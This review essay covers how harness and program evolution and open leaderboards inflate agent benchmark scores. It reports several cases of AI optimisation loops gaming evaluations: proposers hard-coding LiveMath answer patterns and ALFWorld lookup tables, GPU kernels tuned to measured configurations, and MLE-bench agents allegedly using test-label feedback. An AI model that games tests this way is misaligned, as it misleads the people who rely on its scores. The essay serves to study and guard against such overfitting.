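Harness evolution runs each task several times, and an agent with several attempts will solve more tasks whatever its harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* therefore compares harness evolution with simpler methods that get the same number of runs. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1 (the version with 28 repaired tasks), three models, five runs per task, and an initial harness with a single shell tool. The evolution method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), without the part that looks for harnesses other people have already tuned to the benchmark.

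The simplest alternative to harness evolution was parallel sampling, in which the agent makes five independent attempts with the original harness. When both methods could use the benchmark's unit tests, parallel sampling averaged 82.0% and harness evolution 69.7%. Without the tests, the agent had to choose its own best attempt, and parallel sampling averaged 72.3% to harness evolution's 67.4%. A single attempt with the original harness scored 68.2%, so evolution without tests made the agent slightly worse.

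Parallel sampling's 12-point lead with unit tests comes partly from how the two methods are scored. Parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes the tests, whereas harness evolution's 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt with the evolved harness. If harness evolution also gets credit for every task it solved at least once in five runs, it reaches 79.0%, and with GPT-5.4 it comes out slightly ahead. Most of the loop's gain therefore came from having more attempts. The evolved harness raised the single-attempt success rate by only 2.1 points, from 67.6%, on the same tasks that had guided the edits.

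The experimenters then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average was 63.2% before and after.

This result is weaker evidence of severe overfitting than *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* suggests. The evolved harness had gained little even on its own search tasks, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks. The test was also small, with two runs of 34 tasks for each model. If the agent solved each task either 90% or 10% of the time, chance variation between runs alone would give the three-model average a standard error of about 3 points. The experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points.

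A better harness may also have had little room to improve the results. The paper suggests that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, and that the remaining failures may come from the model's limits.

Results were much better on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, letting the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The relative gains on five longer strategy and simulation games were smaller, at 13% and 8.5% for the two models tested. In these experiments, the agent built a separate harness for each game and kept its best score on that game. The aim was to fit the harness to the task, so the results are not evidence that one evolved harness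 would help on new tasks.

### What the gain consists of

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gain on the search set into three parts. They compared the original harness and the evolved one with two further versions. The scaled version is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. The neutral version is the evolved harness without the shortcuts that an analysis agent found in it and a human reviewer confirmed. If S is the score on the search set, then

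extra compute = S(scaled) − S(original)

overfitting = S(evolved) − S(neutral)

remainder = S(neutral) − S(scaled).

In one run on SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the original. Three of the 13 came from extra model calls and three from a rule about patch length. The remaining seven include the benefit of a message telling the agent when an edit had failed to change any file.

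The analysis covered 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, of which 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain in those 21 and extra compute for 14%. The averages differ greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
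| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 cases.

On ALFWorld, the proposer was Claude Opus 4.8. When the agent's model had only 0.8 billion parameters, the proposer expanded the harness from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are and fixed recipes, such as taking anything that needs heating to the microwave. The expanded harness solved all 50 search games without calling the agent's model. It also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, although these included types of chore that Ding and colleagues had left out of the search set. Opus 4.8 may already have known the benchmark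 well enough to write rules for chores it hadn't seen in the search.

LiveMath had a flaw that all three evolution methods exploited. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option saying this was always the right answer. One method wrote code to match the phrase, another made the option its default choice, and the third added an instruction to the prompt. The test questions had the same flaw. With one small model, the evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

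Ding and colleagues count both cases as overfitting, though neither is mainly adaptive overfitting. A harness that solves 93.3% of fresh ALFWorld games has a high true score on ALFWorld's task population. But a lookup table can do well on that population, so a high score is poor evidence of ability elsewhere. A holdout from the same benchmark can't reveal this problem.

Held-out tasks give a better measure of adaptive overfitting. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. In 4 of them, the evolved harness did worse than the original.

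Two of those four were on SWE-bench Verified, where the analysis had found no overfitting and assigned the whole gain to the remainder. Those two gains were only four and six extra tasks out of 48. The significance test compares the winner with the original harness but doesn't account for the winner having been the best of many candidates, so some of these gains may have been luck. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the remainder as an upper limit on general improvement. The SWE-bench result is still encouraging for the weaker models, whose gains carried over to held-out tasks.

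A validation set helped only partly. In 16 cases, Ding and colleagues also kept the version with the best validation score, showing the proposer only the total score. Choosing by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 cases and worsened it in 6. On SWE-bench Verified, it added 8.5 points on average. But the validation set there had only 24 tasks, so each task was worth more than 4 points. Choosing the highest of many such scores brings back selection bias.

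### Programs that recognise the test conditions

The same loop can evolve a program instead of a harness. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new kernel, and the loop kept it only if it beat the previous best on a handful of measured configurations, such as particular grid sizes. At the end, Gallego ran the winner on one configuration the loop had never measured.

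Of 53 kernels that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not carry the gain over. Gallego read the code of all 16 and found several causes:

- Nine kernels had code tuned to the measured configurations and were slow on others. One ran 8.1 times as fast as the original when a certain parameter was 2, as it was in every measurement, but slower than the original when it was 3.
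- Two gave wrong results on the held-out configuration. One of them had become 36.5 times faster on the measured ones.
- Three used a strategy that suited the measured data. For example, a method that worked well on evenly spread values lost its advantage when the values clustered.
- Two were harmless. The original kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so there was no room for improvement.

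Nobody had told the models to exploit the benchmark. Someone reading the code would miss some of the damage. One kernel contained no special cases for particular configurations, but its rewritten subroutine used too much fast memory under the held-out conditions and ran at a third of the original speed.

The count of 16 leaves out failures caused by three task descriptions that named the held-out configuration by mistake. Four winning kernels contained code written specially for that configuration. These kernels passed the final test, so they count as successes. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, this code disappeared. In one task, the winner's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

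Not all of the 16 failures are adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, because many held-out configurations differed in kind from the measured ones. A kernel tuned for one type of arithmetic may do badly on another for the same reason that an agent tuned on Python struggles with Java. Each task also had only one held-out configuration.

Gallego also proved how much a loop like this can inflate a score when the N measured configurations are a random sample. The proof describes an attack that needs only one bit of feedback per round. Suppose a program can recognise which of many equally common types a configuration belongs to. The attacker groups the types in pairs and submits a program that does better on one type and equally worse on its partner. The feedback shows which of the two is more common in the sample. After k rounds, the attacker writes a program that favours the more common type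 in every pair. Its true score hasn't changed, but its measured score has risen by an amount proportional to

√(k/N).

The bit-counting bound grows at the same rate, so no attacker can do much better. For ten rounds of one-bit feedback on three configurations, the bound allows an error larger than the whole range of possible scores, so it gives no protection in practice. Limiting the error to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the loop reports exact timings as Gallego's did. The attack fails when there are so many possible configurations that none is likely to recur, which is why Gallego recommends held-out conditions that a model can't list in advance.

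Evolved programs can also do better on public tests and worse on private ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined four systems on ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, where programs earn a graded score instead of a pass or fail. They took the programs that had set new public records during each search and rescored them on the contest's private tests. In 9 of 30 combinations of system and problem, the private score fell while the public score rose.

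Six of the nine falls were 69 rating points or less, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On a single problem, one system gained 1,606 points on the private tests and another lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did. With so few runs, the results can't show which system is safer.

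### Tuning a second time

Developers usually tune an agent again as new tasks arrive. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) simulated this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They gave each of three methods 200 runs to improve an agent on 12 tasks, then another 200 runs on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. All three researchers work at RELAI, the company that developed one of the methods, RELAI-VCL.

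They report the results after the first round for the 12 search tasks and for all 22 tasks together. The scores on the 10 new tasks follow by subtraction:

| Agent | 12 search tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

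GEPA, which edited only the prompt, improved the agent on the search tasks but made it worse on new ones. This is likely because the lines it added were mostly lessons about particular tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished. It gained the least on the search tasks but the most on new ones. Its second round brought no further improvement.

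RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also filters out narrow tricks. They report that RELAI-VCL led at every stage. After the first round, however, it led because the combined set included the 12 tasks that had guided its edits. On the new tasks alone, it was slightly behind Meta-Harness.

These differences rest on very few runs. Each agent attempted the ten new tasks twice, so GEPA's drop from 50% to 35% is a difference of three runs out of 20, and Meta-Harness led RELAI-VCL by one run. The scores after the second round are search scores again, because all 22 tasks had guided the edits by then. The content of GEPA's prompt is stronger evidence of overfitting than its score.

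### Methods that did better on new tasks

Other groups report that evolving the harness clearly helped on held-out tasks. Their methods limit what the proposer may write, which versions the loop may keep, or both.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, evolved a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, forbids any edit that mentions a particular task, test or private function, or that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. The agent's score rose by 12 points on the 50 tasks and by 8.8 on the other 450. AHE gained 9 points on the 50 tasks but 3.1 on the other 450.

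Even if the original and evolved harnesses gave different results on 40% of the 450 tasks, the standard error of the gain would be about 3 points. The 8.8-point gain is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance, while AHE's 3.1-point gain could be. A small real gain for AHE would also fit the zero average on 34 Terminal-Bench tasks, which were too few to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. With only the ban on task-specific edits, the agent scored 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the held-out ones. They then asked the agent to explain, after each failure, what had been hard about using the harness. This feedback raised the search score to 66.0% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. The theory predicts this pattern, although a drop of 2.6 points on 450 tasks could be due to chance. A final step, which evolves code and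 written guidance separately and then merges the useful edits, raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter split. Its method tuned the agent on one set of tasks, chose the best version on a second and tested that version on a third, with each set drawn from different groups of tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, it tuned the agent on the code of a web browser and tested it on three unrelated projects. Scores on the held-out tasks rose by 9.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, 9.0 on GAIA2 (tasks for a personal assistant on a simulated phone) and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench.

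When Park and colleagues removed the checks on the second set, along with a step that reviewed what each edit had broken, the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 50.6%, below the original harness's 53.0%. In one round, the version without checks kept an edit that redirected a common messaging tool and disrupted many unrelated tasks. Even with the checks, luck still affects the search, and a second complete run of the full method on GAIA2 reached only 58.6%.

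*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores a diagnosis of every run and adapts the harness to each new task by looking up similar past ones. On 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, the method raised the success rate from 72.2% to 80.6%, a gain of about one and a half tasks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals.

The table compares these tests with the zero result on Terminal-Bench.

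| Method | Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Held-out gain | Value of one task | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 34 | 0.0 points | 2.9 points | 10 validation tasks |
| AHE | SWE-bench Verified | 450 | 3.1 | 0.2 | None reported |
| HarnessCompass | SWE-bench Verified | 450 | 8.8 | 0.2 | Ban on task-specific edits |
| AutoSaddler | GAIA2 | 300 | 9.0 | 0.3 | Validation on separate task groups |
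| AutoSaddler | SWE-bench Pro | 237 | 9.6 | 0.4 | Validation on separate task groups |
| AutoSaddler | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40 | 10.0 | 2.5 | Validation on separate task groups |
| MemoHarness | Terminal-Bench | 18 | 8.4 | 5.6 | Selection on validation results |

The best evidence that harness evolution can produce general improvements comes from the three tests that each had more than 200 tasks and a safeguard. AutoSaddler's tests also show that the improvements transfer to different software projects, whereas HarnessCompass's 450 test tasks come from the same projects as its search tasks. The two small Terminal-Bench gains add little evidence by themselves.

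All three groups also tested an evolved harness with other models. The HarnessCompass harness, evolved with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 tasks. AutoSaddler's GAIA2 harness, evolved with Claude Opus 4.6, raised the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points. MemoHarness improved six other models by about 10 points on average on Terminal-Bench. These results make it less likely that the edits help only the model they were evolved with. But a hint about a particular task can also help a new model, so only new tasks can rule out overfitting to the search set.

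Each group found that its own method won, often by a wide margin. In the AutoSaddler tests, Meta-Harness gained 0.2 points on GAIA2 and lost 2.0 on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers had to adapt some rival methods to new benchmarks, and they probably knew their own method better. An independent comparison on a large set of fresh tasks would be more convincing.

### Why thousands of validation examples made a difference

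Bertran and colleagues' research agents also ran an automatic loop, for up to several hundred attempts, yet other agents could reproduce nearly all of their improvements from 32-token summaries. The number of examples explains part of the difference. Suppose a loop produces 20 candidates, each with a true score of 50% and independent errors. The best of them will score about 13 points too high on average on 50 tasks, but only 1.3 points too high on 5,000 examples. Correlated errors would reduce both figures, but the first would still be ten times the second.

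The research agents also got less information from each attempt than a harness proposer does, because in the main experiments they saw only a total validation score. When they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means, they often overfitted. A harness proposer reads the log of every failed search task and can write what it finds directly into the prompt or the code. The first log may reveal a task's peculiarities, so the proposer doesn't need hundreds of rounds to discover them.

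A harness also has room to store what the proposer finds. A 32-token summary can describe a general training method but not the answers to thousands of validation examples. GEPA's 103-line prompt could hold several lines of advice about each of its 12 tasks. HarnessCompass bans task-specific edits, which helps prevent such storage without limiting the harness's length.

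## How open submission biases a leaderboard

Submitting a tuned harness to a leaderboard adds further bias. A team tries several versions in private, picks one, often runs the official evaluation itself, and publishes the score. The next teams start from the top-ranked harness. At each step, a lucky result is more likely to be kept than an unlucky one, and the leaderboard doesn't show the results that were dropped.

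### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing is on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots rather than agents. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents.

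In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

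To test how much a second submission can improve a developer's best score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

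LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough to bias a leaderboard when only the highest score is kept. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average, enough to pass several real competitors.

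The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported conflicting figures. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

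These numbers partly measure different things. The simulated variants differed in true strength, so some of the simulated gain comes from finding a variant that voters prefer, which LMArena regards as a benefit of private testing. Its 11-point estimate covers the part due to luck, which shrinks on the Arena as a released model collects votes on new prompts. If the votes from private testing eventually make up a tenth of a model's total, an initial excess of 22 points shrinks to about 2.

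Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about whether providers had fair access to testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Nevertheless, if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the provider's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

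Private variants give a company data as well as scores, because a company that serves its model through its own interface receives every prompt users send. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. They also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the retrained model.

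### What carries over to agents

Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates an agent's result in the same way. This is harder to detect on public tasks, because outsiders can't count a team's private runs on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, whereas LMArena knows how many variants a company has tested.

Luck also lasts longer on an agent benchmark than on Arena, because the benchmark keeps the same tasks while Arena users keep writing new prompts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares luck from the choice of tasks with luck from individual runs, using seven models, 100 programming tasks and five runs per task. The 95% intervals ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks and from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for run-to-run variation. An organiser who reran a suspiciously good entry on the same tasks would therefore leave most of its luck in place.

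A team's score can depend more on how it counts its runs than on which version it submits. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 63.7%. Counting only the best of the five runs on each task would raise the scores to 80.9% and 71.4% and widen Claude's lead from 3.6 points to 9.5.

Unequal access carries over less directly to agent benchmarks. Teams that can pay for more private runs have an advantage on public tasks. If the tasks are hidden but the organiser calls a company's model over the internet, the company's servers still receive them, which is similar to the data problem on the Arena.

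### Who submits, and what they disclose

Martinez and Franch found in *What's in a Benchmark?* that most entries on SWE-bench's Lite and Verified leaderboards came from industry, particularly small companies and large publicly traded ones. Academic entries were typically open source. A company that sells a coding tool has a commercial reason to publish a good result and withhold a poor one.

Teams disclose little about how they arrived at their entries. When Liu and colleagues audited 254 submissions to four versions of SWE-bench, they found a single usable model name in only 61 of the 134 entries on Verified, and they had to infer the harness from the entry's name. They recommend that teams also report the number of attempts and any change to the official test software.

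Repeat entries give a rare look at the development behind a score. Three entries from different dates paired the epam-ai-run harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Changes to the harness probably explain most of the difference, but the verdicts can't show how much of it would remain on new tasks.

### How little separates the top entries

Selection matters most where entries are close together. Liu and colleagues measure how much of a benchmark distinguishes the agents in a given group by its effective size, the number of tasks that at least one agent in the group solves and at least one fails. All other tasks affect every score equally. Across all 134 entries on Verified, the effective size is 468 of 500 tasks, but it falls quickly as the group is narrowed to the top entries.

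| Group on SWE-bench Verified | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

A second measure, nesting, shows whether agents succeed on the same tasks or have different strengths. If A is the set of tasks that the stronger agent solves and B the set that the weaker one solves, then

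nesting = |A ∩ B| / |B|.

A nesting of 1 means the stronger agent solves every task the weaker one does. If successes fell on tasks at random, the expected nesting would be |A|/n, the stronger agent's score. The two leaders each solve 396 tasks, 378 of them in common, so their nesting is 0.955, compared with 0.792 by chance. Among the 16 entries that solve at least 370 tasks, the median nesting is 0.935, compared with 0.774 by chance.

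High nesting doesn't prove that teams copied one another. The chance value assumes that every task is equally hard, and tasks that are easy for everyone produce nesting by themselves. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each fix would take. They estimated under 15 minutes for 49% of the tasks that all of the top ten solve, but for only 14% of the tasks that none of the ten solve. Entries that use the same few models would also tend to succeed on the same tasks.

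The audit found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where two entries got different results. A typical pair differed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by one. With 61 disagreements, the totals would need to differ by about 15 tasks to be significantly different. The same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on SWE-bench's full Test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, so it can detect differences that are large enough.

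Dropping the tasks that the leaders all solve or all fail widens the gaps between scores without making the ranking more certain. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty entries on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty. The spread grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but no neighbouring pair could be reliably told apart. At the observed rates of disagreement, separating typical neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

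A team can therefore gain several places by luck alone, without changing its agent's code. Suppose an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, or five tasks. The best of five private runs would be about six tasks above the agent's average, and the top eight entries are all within 14 tasks of each other.

The next team then has to decide whose harness to copy, and if it copies the leader's, it also inherits some of the luck behind the leader's score. Liu and colleagues also found that the best harness depends on the model. The harness epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The order of epam-ai-run and a third harness, Agentless, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A team that uses the leader's harness with another model may therefore gain much less than it expects from the ranking. The audit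 compared verdicts and not code, so how often teams copy leaders is unknown.

### When the tests are less precise than the ranking

Errors in the graders add to the uncertainty. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used stricter tests that other researchers had written for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, which would lower a score of 78% to about 64%. A uniform error would not change the ranking, but the rejection rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across the top thirty agents. After allowing for sampling noise, the spread in rejection rates was about 2 points, while neighbouring agents in the top ten are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

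Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents that had not been exactly tied. Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8 pairs, so the reversals don't show that the stricter tests revealed the true order. The order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction. The stricter tests were more useful for identifying the leading group. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards only five agents remained in the top group.

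The problem has grown as the leaders have improved. In September 2024 the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points, and by September 2026 they spanned 3.6. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the top ten on that benchmark or on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, two agents differed significantly from the rest but not from each other. Their test would usually detect a gap of 6.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.4 points.

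Pass-or-fail grading causes some of these ties. ALE-Bench uses graded scores on 40 programming contests, which divide its top ten models into three distinguishable groups. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether each model beat the median human, the ten became a single group. On one Terminal-Bench task, where the goal is to speed up portfolio calculations, every run by three tied models passed, but one model's program ran 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' programs ran 1.3 times as fast. Publishing such measurements would make the ranking more informative, but it would also give developers more feedback per task to tune against. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks include such a measurement.

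### Public and hidden scores in an industrial contest

Hidden tasks let an organiser check whether success on public tasks carries over. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest for industrial maintenance agents that included such a check. All teams used the same Llama 3 70B model. In the planning track they could change the instructions that produced the agent's plan, and in the execution track they could change the code that carried it out. Each team had 50 attempts, and the teams made 300 in total over seven and a half weeks.

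The public leaderboard used 11 scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden scenarios about types of equipment the contestants hadn't seen.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

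Planning scores were lower on the hidden evaluation than on the public one, but the teams kept roughly the same ranking. The average execution score hardly changed, but the ranking changed substantially. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance.

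Eleven scenarios are too few to support a conclusion that strong. The leader fell from eight solved scenarios to five, and the standard error of a score on 11 scenarios is about 15 percentage points for a mid-scoring agent. Even without overfitting, if the teams' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors were independent, the expected correlation between two sets of 11 scenarios would be only about 0.3. With 13 teams, an observed correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.45.

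The 11-point drop in planning is harder to put down to chance, but it has several possible causes. Teams had tuned their prompts to the public scenarios, the organisers had chosen each team's best public score, and the hidden scenarios involved new equipment. The contest can't show how much each contributed. According to Patel and colleagues, the best execution entries added safeguards rather than new agent designs. These safeguards included cleaning up responses, choosing between them, limiting the context and falling back when a step failed.

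The final ranking still favoured teams with high public scores, because the public score counted for 60% of each track and the hidden score for 30%. The former public leader therefore finished about 11 points ahead of the two rising teams in execution, although it had solved two fewer hidden scenarios than either. A third component, meant to count for 10%, was scored from 0 to 1 while the others were scored from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weight, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

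The cap of 50 attempts was also harder to apply than it appears, because the platform recorded attempts by account and more than half of the registered teams listed several. The researchers had to match accounts to teams by hand.

### The dispute over MLE-bench

Teams on MLE-bench grade their own agents and have access to the test answers. OpenAI built the benchmark from 75 past Kaggle contests, and an agent's score is the share of contests in which its predictions would have earned a medal. Kaggle doesn't release its test answers, so the scripts on the *MLE-Bench* page split each contest's public training data into new training and test sets. A team that runs the scripts has the new test answers on its own machine. It runs the agent, grades the output and submits the grading reports.

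In October 2025, GZL11 (2025) announced that Baidu's FM Agent had achieved the best result to date, with medals in 43.6% of contests. By February 2026, the start-up Disarray had reported a medal rate of 77.8%.

The argument began that month, when hundredwz (2026) submitted a score of 62.7% for the LoongFlow team in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. A user, AtrixTang, alleged that the team's agent graded every candidate solution against the test answers and used the scores to decide which solutions to develop further. AtrixTang linked to the relevant code, said the team had acknowledged the behaviour earlier, and asked for a separate leaderboard for such entries. The LoongFlow team did not respond to the allegation in that thread. Another user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check entries without public code in this way. A maintainer replied that teams didn't have to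 publish their code or full methods, and accepted LoongFlow's entry.

OpenAI marked LoongFlow and Disarray in a "Known Leakage" column, which it uses when developers report that their own agent exploits leaked test labels. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article that promotes Baidu's agent, reports that the maintainers set up a separate track for suspect methods on 23 March. It also says that Disarray's agent received pass-or-fail feedback from the private test set and used outside data, and cites the agent's zero error on a GPS task. The GPS result is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI lists a smartphone-positioning contest whose public files make a perfect score trivial.

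Baidu's newer agent then led the main leaderboard with 64.4%. Machine Heart says this entry used no private feedback, and Baidu's team said its agent relied only on a separate validation set. A participant in a later GitHub discussion disputed this, alleging that the only MLE-bench evaluator in Baidu's public code fed test scores back into the search. But that code may not have produced the entry, since BenMyoung wrote in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the public code belonged to the agent's first version.

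BenMyoung was defending an entry from the Korean company Dalpha that would have taken first place. MLE-bench provides a tool that lets agents check whether a file is valid without seeing its score. A user called snl3576 noticed that Dalpha's agent instead used the full grading command, which also returns the score and medal thresholds. BenMyoung answered that the team's software discarded the score and thresholds and told the agent only whether the file was valid. The agent made from fewer than five to more than twenty of these checks per run. The team had not published the function that handled the output, so outsiders couldn't confirm this account.

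According to the same reply, the team had logged the grader's output and found it useful for debugging early in development. This matters more for adaptive overfitting, because if those logs included test scores, the scores could have guided the developers even though the agent never saw them.

Test-set feedback can raise an agent's score substantially. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that choose their final solution by validation score. On a 22-contest version of MLE-bench, choosing by test score instead would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain comes from using the test set only once, at the end, and an agent that uses it to direct the whole search could gain more.

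The maintainers paused submissions in April 2026. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) was submitted anyway in May, with a new disclosure statement that the harness doesn't expose signals from the held-out test set to the agent during its runs. The statement doesn't mention the developers, so it would still be true if a team graded a finished run, read the test scores, revised the harness and started again.

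## How contributed tasks bias the sample

On many community-built benchmarks, outsiders write the tasks as well as the agents, and the maintainers choose which tasks to keep. The error formulas treat a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a task population, but contributed tasks have passed through several rounds of selection. An agent's score can therefore be biased even if nobody tuned the agent to the benchmark.

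### From proposal to accepted task

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has a fairly typical review process. A contributor proposes an idea, and a language model and a human reviewer judge it. The contributor then builds the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader, and submits them as a pull request. The task then goes through automatic checks, trial runs and further human review before the maintainers accept it.

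The trial runs test the grader as well as the task. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, the reference solution must earn full marks, an agent that does nothing must earn none, and an agent told to cheat must fail. Leading agents also attempt the task normally, and a language model reads their logs for signs of a fault.

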